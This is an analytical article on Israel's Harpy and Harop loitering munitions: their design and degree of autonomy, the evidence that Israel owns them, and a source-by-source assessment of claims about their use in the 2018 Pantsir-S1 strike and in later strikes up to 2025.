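# Israel's military use of the Harpy and Harop loitering munitions

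## The two weapons and how Israel came to field them, 1989 to 2017

Harpy and Harop are small loitering munitions made by the state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). They are uncrewed aircraft with built-in warheads that can circle an area for hours before diving on a target and destroying themselves with it. IAI designed Harpy to suppress enemy air defences, which means destroying, blinding or deterring the radars and missile launchers that threaten aircraft. Harop came later and has a wider range of targets, including air defence systems, tanks and command posts.

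The two weapons differ mainly in the seeker each carries in its nose. Harpy has an anti-radiation seeker, which homes on the radio emissions of a working radar, and it can dive on a target without anyone's approval. Harop has an electro-optical seeker, a day and infrared camera that sends its picture to an operator on the ground. As IAI usually describes it, a person picks Harop's target and can call off the attack.

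Azerbaijan, a foreign customer, accounts for most of the publicly documented combat use, having used Harop against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020. Far less is publicly known about Israel's own use.

### The missile problem, 1973 to 1989

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, their armies advanced under a dense air defence of fixed SA-2 and SA-3 missile batteries, mobile SA-6 batteries, shoulder-fired SA-7s and radar-directed guns. Pilots who flew low to avoid the missiles came within range of the guns. In *Defending the Sky*, a history of Israeli drone operations, Tovy (2024) estimates that the Israeli air force lost about a hundred aircraft to these defences.

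The worst single failure was Operation Doogman-5, on the second day of the war. The air force set out to destroy the Syrian batteries facing the Golan Heights, but its intelligence on the mobile ones was out of date. It hit two fixed batteries and none of the mobile SA-6s, and lost six F-4 Phantoms. The decoy drone squadron launched its drones too early. Syrian crews fired at them, but no Israeli aircraft arrived while the launchers were being reloaded.

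Israel spent the next nine years working out how to find a mobile battery and hit it before it moved. It relied partly on two Israeli-built reconnaissance drones, the Mastiff and the Scout. In June 1982, during the invasion of Lebanon, these drones tracked Syrian batteries in the Bekaa Valley while decoys imitated fighter aircraft. Syrian crews exposed their positions by switching on their radars and firing, and Israeli aircraft launched anti-radiation missiles at the radars. Bombs and ground fire then destroyed the launchers. Tovy counts 30 batteries and some 85 Syrian aircraft destroyed in the three-day campaign, and two Israeli aircraft lost to ground fire.

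Harpy was not used in the 1982 campaign, since IAI first tested it in 1989, but the campaign helps explain its design. In The War Zone's *Meet Israel’s ‘Suicide Squad’ of Self-Sacrificing Drones*, the editor Tyler Rogoway argues that Israeli manufacturers wanted to combine the steps of the 1982 sequence in a single drone, which would wait for a radar to come on and then attack it without having to pass the radar's position to a crewed aircraft.

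Rogoway adds that Israel adapted existing drones to the job in the years after 1982. In its sales brochure *HARPY* (2025), IAI credits the weapon with "over 40 Years" of operational experience, which would date its first use to no later than 1985, before the first test. The adapted drones might explain the discrepancy, or the figure may just be marketing exaggeration.

Sources also disagree about where the design came from. *Uninhabited Middle East* (2026), published by the London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), traces Harpy to a German project, the Drohne Anti-Radar. According to another account, the South African firm Kentron sold IAI the plans for its ARD-10 drone in the late 1980s. Israel has called the weapon indigenous.

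### How an attack runs

Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* gives the fullest public description of a Harpy mission. Before launch, a crew in a ground control station programs each drone with a route and a patrol area. A rocket booster launches the drone from a sealed canister on a truck, and the drone then flies by itself through a series of waypoints to the patrol area. There its seeker searches for radar signals. When it picks one up, the onboard computer compares the signal with a stored library of hostile emitters and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the drone dives almost vertically and its warhead explodes just above the antenna.

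If the radar stops transmitting during the dive, the drone can break off and resume circling. If it finds no radar, it destroys itself over a designated area.

People therefore choose the patrol area, the timing and the contents of the library before launch. After launch, the weapon selects and strikes a target without further human decision, which is what "autonomous attack" means here. IAI itself markets Harpy as "fully autonomous". This autonomy is narrow. Harpy recognises types of radio signal, and the published sequence includes no check of what or who is beside the antenna.

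Harpy can be useful without hitting anything, because the threat of attack can keep radar crews from switching on. A conventional anti-radiation missile arrives fast and from a fairly predictable direction, and the danger passes within minutes. Harpy can circle for hours, threatening any radar crew that switches on during that time. A crew that keeps its radar off cannot use it to guide missiles, although Harpy cannot find the radar while it is off.

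Harop addresses that gap. IAI reportedly began work on it in the late 1990s and unveiled it in 2009, around the Aero India air show. Flight International described it as a bigger, improved Harpy with a 23 kg warhead, six hours' endurance, and a satellite data link that let an operator select targets while the weapon loitered. IAI now advertises an endurance of nine hours.

A Harop also leaves a canister and flies itself to a holding area, but the procedure then differs. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) reproduces IAI text describing the next steps. The operator directs one of the waiting weapons towards the target area, looks at the video and selects a target. The Harop then tracks that target and dives on it. Until late in the dive, the operator can abort the attack and the weapon goes back to loitering. IAI calls this operator control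 "man in the loop".

The company's more recent wording is looser. The highlights in IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) include both "Autonomous platform operation" and "Man-in-the-loop attack", which are compatible if the first refers to flying and the second to striking. But according to the main text, Harop itself locates and identifies targets and plans an attack route, while a remote operator supervises and may abort "if required". Supervising an attack is a weaker role than choosing the target. The brochure does not specify how much of the search the software does before a person looks at the screen.

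### The dispute over Harop's seeker

Several outside accounts describe a second way for Harop to attack. Airforce Technology, a trade website, lists two guidance modes, an anti-radar homing system for targets that emit radar signals and a camera used by an operator for those that do not. The War Zone describes similar modes and adds that a Harop can carry both sensors at once, so it can use the camera to find a radar that has stopped transmitting. DIMSE, an online database of Israeli arms exports, lists both a fully autonomous mode and an operator-controlled one.

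If these accounts are right, a video of a Harop hitting a radar vehicle could show an autonomous attack. That possibility applies to the May 2018 strike on a Syrian Pantsir-S1, a Russian truck-mounted air defence system with its own radar.

When IAI announced a naval version in September 2017, it instead called Harpy an autonomous anti-radiation weapon and Harop a camera-guided, man-in-the-loop one (IAI, 2017). IAI makes the same distinction in its current product pages and brochures, which also include a third, smaller weapon, the Mini Harpy, which IAI launched in 2019.

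| Weapon | Seeker, according to IAI | Control of the attack, according to IAI |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Anti-radiation | Fully autonomous, "fire and forget" |
| Harop | Day and infrared camera | Operator in the loop, with an abort function |
| Mini Harpy | Both | Operator in the loop, or fully autonomous as an option |

The outside descriptions of Harop therefore fit the Mini Harpy almost exactly. Confusion between the two cannot fully explain those descriptions, because Rogoway was writing within a year of the April 2016 fighting between Azerbaijan and Armenia, well before the Mini Harpy appeared. He may have had an early or proposed configuration in mind. Defense Update mentions that IAI was already offering foreign clients a Harpy successor that would pair radar-seeking drones with others that could visually identify a silent target.

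The best evidence against a dual-seeker Harop comes from IAI's marketing for the Mini Harpy. In *MINI HARPY* (2025), IAI calls that weapon the only loitering munition with both a camera and an anti-radiation seeker, and says it combines the advantages of Harop and Harpy. The claim would make no sense if the ordinary Harop already had both sensors. It is doubtful for the world market, since Watts and Bode list both sensors on Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, but IAI should know which sensors its own weapons carry.

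Watts and Bode leave it unclear whether Harop has a radio-frequency (RF) seeker. They classify it as an anti-radiation system and quote analysts who say it can home on radar signals without human intervention, but the only sensors they list for it are cameras. Airforce Technology refers at one point to "the electro-optical sensor of the RF seeker", which confuses two separate devices.

The camera-only description is much better supported for the Harop that IAI has sold since at least 2017. Brochures for export customers do not rule out an earlier model, or a special Israeli one, that also had a radar seeker, but no public document shows that such a version entered service.

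### Evidence that Israel owns them

The most authoritative statement that Israel bought weapons from this family comes from the seller, IAI. At the launch of the Mini Harpy, Boaz Levy, then head of IAI's missile and space division, said it combined two earlier systems that had "sold thousands of units in Israel and abroad". Lappin, in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, identifies the two as Harop and Harpy. Levy did not say how many of each type were sold or how many went to Israel, so Israel could have had many Harpys and hardly any Harops.

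Defense Update, an independent source, lists the Israel Air Force as an operator of Harpy, along with the armed forces of Turkey, South Korea, China and India. It describes the standard battery offered for sale as three trucks with 18 launchers each, enough to launch 54 drones in a coordinated attack, but does not say how many batteries Israel has.

*Israel* (2014), an inventory of the country's forces from the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, also lists Harpy as in stock and in service, with a plus sign in place of a number. The entry is marked "according to foreign publications", so it may repeat reports like Defense Update's. Until 2022, as Tovy notes, military censors kept the Israeli press from reporting on the air force's use of drones in attacks, and citing foreign publications is one way Israelis can write about censored subjects.

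A third source is weaker than its author's background suggests. *Airpower in 20th Century*, a volume on the Italian defence ministry's website, contains a chapter by a veteran of Israel's early drone programme. The chapter lists Harpy among the air force's aircraft as a "suicide" platform for use against air defences, but the author says the list is taken from Wikipedia.

The evidence that Israel fielded Harop is weaker. Airforce Technology reports that the Israeli armed forces ordered it but gives no date, quantity or price, although it does report that India ordered ten for $100 million in September 2009. The Tel Aviv inventory of 2014 lists Harop among the products of Israeli industry but not among the air force's holdings. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel, Germany jointly develop UAV arms system* named only India and Turkey as reported users, but given the censorship, an Israeli newspaper's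 omission of Israel is weak evidence that Israel did not have the weapon. Watts and Bode list Israel first among Harop's users but cite no source for this, and their summary of the weapon's status names Azerbaijan, India, Turkey and "possibly other militaries", but not Israel.

The claim that the Israeli Navy has Harop in operational use rests on one unsourced sentence in the DIMSE database. IAI presented the naval version as already operational in September 2017, without naming a navy that had it, and announced a contract with an unnamed Asian navy in February 2021. The War Zone's *Ship-Launched Version Of The Israeli Harop Suicide Drone* (2021) treated this as the first sale of the naval version. That is a little at odds with DIMSE's claim, but Israel's navy could easily have bought Harop without public notice, so the two reports can both be true. DIMSE also listed no known Israeli use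 of Harop in combat, which conflicts with the reports of strikes from 2018 onwards.

Taken together, this makes Israeli ownership of Harpy close to certain and ownership of Harop by 2017 likely.

Almost everything about Israel's Harpy and Harop, beyond the fact that it owns them, is secret. Israel has published no figures for either weapon and has not named a unit that operates them. Sadot and Franke (2016), in *Global Perspectives on Israel and Russia*, cite a standard reference work, *The Military Balance 2015*, which listed three Israeli drone squadrons, all for reconnaissance. Tovy reviews each of the air force's drone squadrons and the artillery's drone units, and assigns neither Harpy nor Harop to any of them. It is also unclear which version of the Harpy Israel now has. In 2016 IAI showed an improved model, the Harpy NG, with longer endurance and a seeker that covers more radar frequencies.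 Watts and Bode say only that it "may" be in Israeli service.

The rules of use, which matter most for any argument about autonomy, are equally unknown. Outsiders cannot tell who approves the list of radar signals that a Harpy will attack, how tightly commanders limit its patrol area, or whether a Harop operator must get permission before a dive. Watts and Bode include a general warning in their catalogue that a weapon may have autonomous features its owner has never fielded. Tovy found no information on any combat use of Harpy or Harop by the Israeli air force up to 2014.

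## The strike on a Syrian Pantsir-S1 in May 2018

The best-known claim that Israel has used a Harop in combat is based on ten seconds of seeker footage, recorded by the weapon's own camera until impact. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) released the footage on 10 May 2018, and it shows a weapon diving on a Syrian Pantsir-S1 at an airfield in Damascus. There is good evidence that the strike happened and where, but the evidence about which weapon Israel used is much weaker, and the Harop is only one of three candidates.

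### The night of 9 and 10 May

Israel had spent the previous weeks striking Iranian bases and personnel in Syria. Around midnight on 9 May, forces in Syria fired about 20 Grad and Fajr-5 rockets at Israeli positions on the Golan Heights, a plateau Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Israel blamed the Quds Force, the foreign operations branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but an Iranian official denied any involvement. According to the IDF, Israel's Iron Dome defences intercepted four rockets and the rest fell inside Syria (Shaikh, 2018, *Israel, Iran Exchange Missile Fire in Syrian Theater*).

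The Israeli air force replied within hours. It struck 50 Iranian targets, including headquarters, weapons stores and observation posts, according to Helmhold's *Israel strikes Syrian SA22 air defense battery* (2018). The Russian defence ministry counted about 60 missiles fired from fighter jets and 10 from ground launchers, according to Sputnik's *Syrian Air Defense System Destroyed by Israel Was Allegedly Unarmed (PHOTO)* (2018). Business Insider reported at least 23 deaths, including five Syrian soldiers.

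Syrian air defence crews fired at the Israeli aircraft. The IDF said that it had warned them not to, and that it responded by attacking SA-5, SA-2, SA-22 (NATO's name for the Pantsir-S1) and SA-17 systems. Helmhold reported that Israel destroyed five batteries in all. The IDF published film of only one of these strikes that day, the one on the Pantsir.

### What the film shows

The Pantsir-S1 is a short-range system designed to shoot down whatever gets past longer-range missiles such as the S-300. Its turret, mounted on an eight-wheeled truck, carries up to 12 missiles, two 30 mm cannon and radars for finding and tracking targets. A camera-based sight also lets the crew track a target without radar. The brief clip started a long argument because Russia had been advertising the system as almost 100% effective, and it is designed to stop precision weapons like the one in the film.

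In the film, the camera descends towards a truck parked in the open on tarmac, with enough of the runway and taxiways in view to identify the airfield. The turret's weapons point to the rear. Three people stand beside the vehicle, and one of them runs towards it seconds before impact. The picture then cuts out, so the film does not show the explosion or the state of the vehicle afterwards.

The most thorough check is *#BreakingSyria* (2018) by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a group at the Atlantic Council in Washington that investigates online images. DFRLab matched the runway and taxiways to Mezzeh military airport and worked out where on the airfield the truck had stood. It then compared satellite images of that spot from 4 and 10 May. The ground was darker in the later image, and DFRLab interpreted the dark area as burned tarmac and the remains of the vehicle. A journalist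 at the German newspaper *Bild* also identified the site as Mezzeh.

DFRLab mistakenly placed Mezzeh in the south-east of Damascus, when the airfield lies south-west of the old city. It may have confused Mezzeh's direction with that of Damascus International Airport, which is to the south-east and which Israel also struck that night. The mistake does not weaken the identification, because DFRLab relied on the runway layout rather than the compass direction. DFRLab also measured about four kilometres from the vehicle to the presidential palace, which fits Mezzeh's real position.

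A photograph of a burned-out Pantsir soon appeared online. DFRLab could not verify it because the file had no location data. Corporal Frisk (2018), a defence blog, compared the photograph with the film and found that they matched as far as anyone could tell. In both, the weapon had struck just behind the cab and the turret faced backwards, so the photograph is probably genuine. DFRLab also could not confirm social media posts that named soldiers killed in the strike, though it thought the running man had little chance of surviving.

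Some viewers suggested that the vehicle was a decoy, because its crew had left it uncovered on open tarmac. Corporal Frisk argues persuasively that nobody would run towards a decoy that was about to be hit.

### Delilah, Spike NLOS or Harop

The film rules out Harpy, whose anti-radiation seeker produces no picture. The weapon must also have had a data link, because its camera had to transmit the film before being destroyed on impact. Someone could have been watching the picture and steering, but the film does not show who or what chose the target.

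All three candidates carry a camera and can send its picture back. Delilah is a jet-powered cruise missile from Israel Military Industries, with a range of about 250 km. The Aviationist's *The Israeli Air Force Has Just Released A Video Of A Pantsir-S1* (2018) quotes the Israeli air force's description of how it works. An aircraft launches the missile towards an area where intelligence suggests there is a target. The missile's camera sends a picture to a screen in the rear cockpit, where the navigator looks for the target and directs the missile onto it. If the target has moved, or if civilians appear, the navigator can press a button to make the missile resume circling. Harop's operator can search, strike and abort in much the same way, but from the ground.

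Spike NLOS ("non-line-of-sight") is a long-range anti-tank missile made by the Israeli company Rafael. Crews can fire it from a vehicle or helicopter at a target they cannot see directly and guide it using images from a camera in its nose.

The Aviationist thought the weapon was a Delilah missile. Most sources reported that F-16I fighters, which carry Delilah, had flown the raid, and the missile's range would let them fire from a safe distance. The clip also resembled other Delilah videos online. The blog Corporal Frisk tentatively reached the same conclusion because the sight picture (the view and markings in the weapon's display) seemed to match Delilah better than the other two. The blog said this was the only evidence it had seen either way.

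The presence of F-16Is shows that Delilah was available, but Israel could have launched something else at the same time, and Russia counted ten ground-launched missiles that night. The resemblance to other films is better evidence because it concerns the weapon itself. However, neither source published a side-by-side comparison, and military censors can crop a film or remove its markings before release.

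Range counts against Spike NLOS. Mezzeh airfield is about 40 km from the nearest ground that Israel held in 2018, and published figures for the missile's range at the time were usually 25 to 30 km. If those figures are right, a ground crew on the Golan Heights could not have reached the airfield with it. A helicopter could have, but only by crossing into Syrian or Lebanese airspace on a night of heavy anti-aircraft fire. Delilah and Harop could both cover the distance several times over, so range does not help distinguish between them.

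The damage does not show which weapon was used either. Corporal Frisk judged that all three weapons have warheads small enough to wreck the truck and leave the turret recognisable, as in the photograph. Delilah's warhead weighs about 30 kg and Flight International gave 23 kg for Harop's, a difference too small to detect from a single picture of a burned vehicle. Fragments might identify the weapon, because Delilah has a jet engine and Harop a propeller, but none of these accounts mentions any.

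The speed of the approach might also help identify the munition. Harop's published top speed is a little over 400 km/h, so it would cover just over a kilometre in ten seconds, while a Delilah diving at its maximum speed would cover nearly three. An analyst could measure the speed using the runway at Mezzeh, which is about 2.5 km long, for scale, provided that the IDF had not altered the clip's speed. A fast approach would rule out Harop, but a slow one would leave the question open because Delilah can also fly slowly. None of these accounts includes such a measurement.

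### Did the IDF name the weapon?

According to DFRLab, the IDF said the camera was aboard "a Spike NLOS cruise missile". Such an official identification would outweigh all the evidence above. But in its post, reproduced in The Algemeiner's *Israeli Military Publishes Footage of Strike on Syrian Aerial Defense System* (2018), the IDF said only that it had struck "an SA22 aerial interception system" as part of a wider attack. The longer IDF statement quoted by The Aviationist doesn't name a weapon either. Helmhold, who cites the IDF spokesperson's office, describes a camera on an Israeli "rocket".

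The wording probably came from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. RT's first report on 11 May, *VIDEO of Israeli rocket hitting Syrian SA-22 aerial defense system* (2018), also mentioned only a rocket. Its follow-up, *'It was either disabled or out of ammo'*, said the IDF had released footage "taken aboard a Spike NLOS cruise missile". Spike NLOS is not a cruise missile, so DFRLab's article is unlikely to have used the same phrase by coincidence. DFRLab also used RT's interview and credited RT for the wreck photograph. RT's sentence leaves unclear whether the description was the IDF's or RT's own, and DFRLab seems to have taken it as the IDF's.

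Other outlets identified the weapon in the same official film differently. Báo Nghệ An's *The moment an Israeli missile crashed into a Syrian Pantsir-S1 combat vehicle*, from a Vietnamese newspaper, stated as fact that the camera was on a Delilah. The Russian news agency TASS was still unsure in January 2020. Its report, preserved in Equipo Nizkor's *Designer explains how Israel managed to hit Pantsyr-S system in Syria* (2020), attributed the strike to a guided missile "presumably" fired from a Spike system, which suggests that TASS did not know of any official Israeli identification.

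The IDF's silence does not show which weapon it used, because armed forces often publish strike films without naming the weapon. The silence is not a reason to favour Harop, even though Israel had said nothing about using Harop and the air force had written openly about Delilah.

### How the Harop claim spread

The Harop was suggested as the weapon within days of the strike. Corporal Frisk noticed that pro-Assad accounts sharing the wreck photograph often mentioned it, while other sources tended to favour the Delilah or Spike NLOS. On 12 May Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, published an article about the photograph, mostly covering a claim by the Russian war correspondent Alexander Kots that the Pantsir had run out of missiles. In its only sentence on the weapon, Sputnik said that "the image suggests" a Harop, despite earlier claims of a Delilah or a Spike NLOS.

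Sputnik gave no reason for naming the Harop. It cited no fragment, pattern of damage or other detail in the photograph that would distinguish a Harop, and Kots's quoted remarks do not mention the weapon. Its mention of the Harop may repeat what people were already writing under the picture.

By 14 May, Al-Masdar News, a website sympathetic to the Syrian government, had published the claim under the same headline as Sputnik's, which strongly suggests a reprint. Wikipedia's article on Harop cites the Al-Masdar page when it credits the weapon with destroying the Pantsir, so its claim probably rests on Sputnik's unexplained sentence. Wikipedia's article on Delilah lists an SA-22 among the targets of Delilah missiles on the same date, so the encyclopedia appears to credit both weapons with the same kill.

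T-Intelligence (2019), a website that analyses military events, repeated the Harop attribution in January 2019 while discussing a later Israeli raid. It wrote that the drone "was credited" with the May 2018 strike on the Pantsir, without saying by whom. It also wrongly stated in the same passage that the Harop carries no warhead, which suggests that the writer had not looked closely at the weapon.

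None of these steps added evidence. Several of the sources that name Harop may repeat one guess, so their number is a poor guide to how likely it is. Harop is still possible, because it was built for attacks like this one, it could have reached Mezzeh, and Israel probably owned it by then. Delilah has the same advantages and is the most likely of the three, because two outside assessments that briefly compared the film with the weapon also support it. Spike NLOS is the hardest to fit to the distance.

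### Was the Pantsir ready to fire?

Russian commentators were more concerned with the Pantsir's reputation than with the weapon that hit it. Aytech Bizhev, a former deputy commander of the Russian air force, told RT that the Pantsir must either have run out of ammunition or been switched off, because a working one would have shot the missile down. He added that the system needs three to five minutes to become operational and that no crew can stay on full alert all the time. Mikhail Khodorenok, a retired colonel who writes on military affairs, pointed out that the vehicle was neither camouflaged nor in a prepared position.

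Bizhev's reasoning is partly circular because it assumes that a working Pantsir cannot fail. Both men spoke as retired officers. Business Insider nevertheless attributed Bizhev's two explanations to "Moscow", and DFRLab attributed a similar argument to the Russian defence ministry without quoting any ministry statement.

The correspondent Kots saw burned missile tubes, a radar out of combat position and raised hydraulic supports in the photograph of the wreck, and concluded that the crew had fired everything and was waiting to reload. *More Details About Destruction Of Pantsir-S System By Israel (Photo, Video)*, from the pro-Russian website South Front, gives nearly the same interpretation of the photograph and adds that the vehicle was getting ready to move.

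The system's chief designer, Valery Slugin, gave the most detailed account in January 2020. He told TASS that Israel hit the vehicle only because the crew stayed in place after firing all its missiles. StrategyPage (2020), which misdates the strike to early 2019, adds that, according to Slugin, the Pantsir had just destroyed eight targets and was waiting for a resupply vehicle. Slugin also reportedly said that Israeli intelligence had traced it through a crew member's mobile phone. He may have had access to Syrian or Russian reports, but he also had an obvious interest in blaming the crew, and no independent source confirms the eight kills.

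DFRLab found the Russian explanations unconvincing. It expected the operators to keep the system loaded because Israeli and Iranian forces had been exchanging fire, and nobody in the film appears to be reloading it. But DFRLab's account is inconsistent. It says in its introduction that the Pantsir was destroyed "without firing a single shot", but later accepts that the burnt tubes might mean the vehicle had engaged Israeli jets.

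The tubes are weaker evidence than either side assumed, because the fire that burned the truck might have scorched them just as a missile launch would. The raised supports are more informative. A Pantsir's crew lowers them to steady the vehicle for accurate gunfire, so raising them would fit a crew preparing to leave. It would not prove that the vehicle was helpless, because a Pantsir can fire on the move. Even with no missiles left, the crew would have had the two cannon, which Bizhev had said could bring down incoming missiles. A lack of ammunition would therefore explain the hit only if the cannon were empty too, which Kots did not claim.

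The best evidence that the vehicle was not ready is the three figures beside it in the film. A Pantsir has a crew of up to three, so if these figures were the crew, as RT thought likely, nobody was at the controls. Corporal Frisk accepted that the Pantsir was probably out of missiles or otherwise not operational, but blamed Syrian training. The crew should have hidden the vehicle if it still had missiles, and had no reason to stay in the open without them. On this view, the strike is weak evidence of how well a properly operated Pantsir would perform.

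The accounts contradict each other most directly on the radar. Kots and South Front both wrote that it was not in combat position. The blog Corporal Frisk concluded that it was raised in both the film and the photograph, because the U-shaped frame that holds it up is visible. On a vehicle packed for travel, the radar would lie flat and hide the frame. The blog's reading is stronger because it identified the part it relied on and the other two accounts did not. The two descriptions may be compatible if Kots and South Front meant that the whole turret faced the wrong way.

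A raised radar may still be switched off or broken. A crew wary of anti-radiation weapons might keep it off and rely on the camera sight. The film cannot show whether the Pantsir's radar was transmitting, because neither ordinary nor infrared cameras detect radio waves. Even if the weapon was a Harop and had the radar-homing seeker that some outside accounts describe, it is unknown whether the Pantsir was emitting a signal for it to follow.

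## Later reports of Israeli use, January 2019 to 2026

After May 2018, reports linked Israel to the Harop on three more occasions: strikes near Damascus in January 2019, a naval raid on Syria in December 2024, and the war with Iran in June 2025. None of these reports concerns the Harpy. In each case, someone other than Israel named the weapon.

### The Damascus film of January 2019

On 20 January 2019 Israel and Iranian forces in Syria began their most serious exchange of fire since the previous May. *Israel hits Iranian and Syrian targets*, an article by Binnie for the defence publisher Janes, quotes the Russian defence ministry as saying four Israeli F-16s fired seven missiles from the Mediterranean at Damascus International Airport. Iranian forces then fired a surface-to-surface missile at the Golan Heights, which Israel's Iron Dome intercepted. Israel struck again overnight, and on 21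 January the IDF released a short film of attacks on Syrian air defences.

The first part of the film shows a launcher south of the airport firing two missiles at incoming weapons and then bursting into flames. In the second part, the camera dives towards a Pantsir that appears inactive. DFRLab confirmed that the strikes took place near the airport by matching dug-in positions in the first part with satellite images. T-Intelligence published coordinates for both targets, placing the Pantsir on the airport grounds.

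Binnie's article calls the pictures "missile seeker footage" and does not name the weapon. DFRLab thought they probably came from a "self-destructing drone", but did not name a model or explain why it thought a drone was more likely than a missile.

T-Intelligence wrote that Harop had "likely" hit the Pantsirs. It described Harop's capabilities but cited nothing in the film that would distinguish it from another camera-guided weapon. Most of its analysis concerned the crew. It argued that they had used up their missiles, received a warning that anti-radiation missiles were homing on their radar, switched the radar off and fled. The film offers some support for this, since the radar looks inactive and a possible reloading vehicle stands a few metres behind the Pantsir. But T-Intelligence also relied on a warm patch that it took for an open cab door and later identified as a running generator.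 That correction removes the main sign of a hasty escape. The warning is also doubtful, because an anti-radiation seeker only receives radio signals and emits nothing that could alert a crew. The Pantsir's own radar might have detected an approaching weapon, but not how it was guided.

If the radar was off, a radar-homing seeker would have had no signal from it to follow during the dive. T-Intelligence says Harop has such a seeker, but going by its account of the strike, the camera more likely guided the munition.

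In The National Interest's *Israel Secret Kamikaze Drones are Killing Syria’s Air Defenses* (2019), Sébastien Roblin reports that Syrian troops described the munitions on social media as relatively slow and said they left winged debris. From this, the Syrian military commentator Mohammed Salah Alftayeh concluded that the weapon was probably a Harop. This evidence is limited, but it is better than any offered for the May 2018 strike.

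The soldiers' posts are second-hand, and the article includes no photograph of the debris. Wings do not identify the weapon as a Harop, because Delilah and many guided bombs also have them. Roblin mentions Delilah and bombs fitted with SPICE, an Israeli guidance kit, as possibilities. His technical figures are also questionable. The top speed of 115 miles per hour and the 70-pound warhead he gives for Harop match the figures usually published for the older Harpy. DIMSE describes a film of an Azerbaijani Harop diving at more than 250 miles per hour. That is still slower than most missiles, but a witness who saw only the final dive might not have thought it slow.

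The headline presents the drone attacks as fact, without the article's caution. The same is true of Roblin's *How Israel's Kamikaze Drones Are Causing Problems for Syria*, a repost on the website Warrior Maven.

Roblin also noticed that the launcher in the first part of the film catches fire before the weapon carrying the camera reaches it, so something else had already hit it. The IDF's film therefore shows only some of the weapons Israel used that night, and the one that destroyed this launcher may not have had a camera.

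The case that Israel used the Harop is a little stronger here than in May 2018 because it includes reported observations of the munitions. It would need a photograph of the winged debris to be convincing.

### Gaza in 2021 and the DIMSE statement

Israeli warships attacked targets in Gaza in May 2021. The War Zone used the tag "Harop" on its report about the attacks, *Israeli Warships Fire Missiles At Gaza While Hamas Takes Aim* (Newdick, 2021). The tag may refer only to background on what the navy owns, so it is not evidence that a ship launched a Harop. In *Israeli Navy engages in defensive and offensive operations in Gaza*, Sharma cites local media reports of more than 100 naval attacks with guns and ship-launched missiles.

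DIMSE says on an undated page that it knows of no Israeli combat use of Harop "to date". The page mentions a film published in April 2021 and export contracts that IAI announced that year, so DIMSE must have written or updated it in 2021 or later. By then, outside observers had already credited Harop with the strikes of 2018 and 2019. DIMSE's editors either missed those claims or did not accept them.

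The page mentions nothing later than 2021, so it was probably written before the reports from 2024 and 2025 and is not evidence against them. It also reflects only what DIMSE knew.

### The naval raid of December 2024

Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria collapsed on 8 December 2024, and Israel spent the following days destroying the weapons that government had left behind. According to the IDF (2024), navy missile ships struck the ports of Latakia and Minet el-Beida on 9 December, where 15 Syrian naval vessels were docked. The IDF said the attack destroyed dozens of anti-ship missiles, but did not say what the ships had fired.

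The claim that the Israeli navy used Harop in the attack comes from a headline on the Dutch naval news site Marineschepen.nl. Other specialists suggested different weapons. The War Zone's *Israel Lays Waste To Syria’s Missile Boats* (2024) observed that the IDF's clips show munitions with an operator in the loop. It named two such weapons in Israeli naval service: the naval version of Spike NLOS, and Green Dragon, a small loitering munition made, like Harop, by IAI. 19FortyFive's *Israeli Missile Boats Blew Up Syria’s Navy* considered those two the likeliest, without ruling out larger anti-ship missiles. Its author, Roblin, had reported Harop as the likely weapon in 2019 but did not suggest it this time.

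DIMSE lists "Mini Harop" as another name for Green Dragon, so a source who said "Harop" could have meant the smaller weapon. This possible explanation would reconcile the Dutch headline with the American assessments.

Besides sinking ships in port, the same operation included some suppression of enemy air defences. The commander of the missile boat INS Herev told The Jerusalem Post (2024) that his ship was on its way to Latakia when it received new orders to help the air force by destroying several anti-aircraft missile batteries. The ship hit the batteries and withdrew to open water, and the navy postponed the attack on the port by nearly a day. Officers interviewed in JNS's *How Israel destroyed Assad’s Syrian Navy* similarly said that the missile boats attacked the batteries to open a corridor for fighter jets, which then struck missile stores and launchers on the shore.

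None of these officers named the weapon used on the batteries. The naval Harop would suit the task, but other weapons could also have done it. The Maritime Executive's *Israeli Missile Boat Commander Details Attack on Syria's Navy* (2024) says that Herev can carry eight Harpoon anti-ship missiles, but the ship's full armament that night is unknown. If Herev came close to the coast, Spike NLOS or Green Dragon could have reached batteries near the shore.

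An earlier raid fits Harop's range better. In September 2024 Israeli commandos attacked an underground missile factory at Masyaf in western Syria. According to Ynetnews' *Israeli Navy’s new missile ships in an expanding battlefield*, navy ships supported them by striking deep inside Syria from more than 100 km away. That distance is well beyond the usual published ranges of Spike NLOS and Green Dragon, but within Harop's. But Ynetnews does not name Harop, and the navy has other long-range missiles.

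### Debris from Zanjan, June 2025

The only physical evidence comes from Iran. Israel began a 12-day air campaign there on the night of 12 June 2025, and three days later Iran's Fars News Agency published a picture of debris from Zanjan Province, in the north-west. The Open Source Munitions Portal, an online archive of munition images, lists the debris tentatively as a Harop. Its entry describes a guided munition that had been fired and had functioned, with rivets, electronic or hydraulic parts, and white Latin letters and numerals on a grey or silver surface. The entry lists no target.

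OSMP uses "Tentative Model" as a standard heading for "The specific model of munition pictured", and the field covers 209 models. The word "tentative" therefore does not make this identification weaker than others in the archive, but it does mean that the identification is a working judgement that has not been confirmed.

More seriously, the Zanjan entry has no analyst's note explaining the choice of Harop. Another OSMP entry for a Harop, dated 8 May 2025, during the fighting between India and Pakistan, has a note with reasoning that readers can check. It identifies an AR731-4000 rotary engine made by the British company UAV Engines, and compares it with the differently marked engines in Harops from the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia. Even an engine may not fully distinguish a Harop from a Harpy, since published specifications for Harpy list an engine from the same AR731 family.

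Distance is another reason for caution, because Zanjan is more than 1,000 km from Israel and a Harop launched from Israeli territory would have spent most of its advertised nine hours in the air getting there. Its operator would also have needed a satellite link. A launch from closer to the target would solve both problems, and there is some evidence that Israel operated drones from inside Iran. OSMP's *Iran-Israel conflict June 2025* includes a picture from Iranian state media of an attack drone found beside manufacturing equipment and spare components. The analyst concludes in a note that the drone was probably built or assembled in Iran, but does not identify it as a Harop. A Harop also normally needs a launch canister, which would be harder to hide than a small drone.

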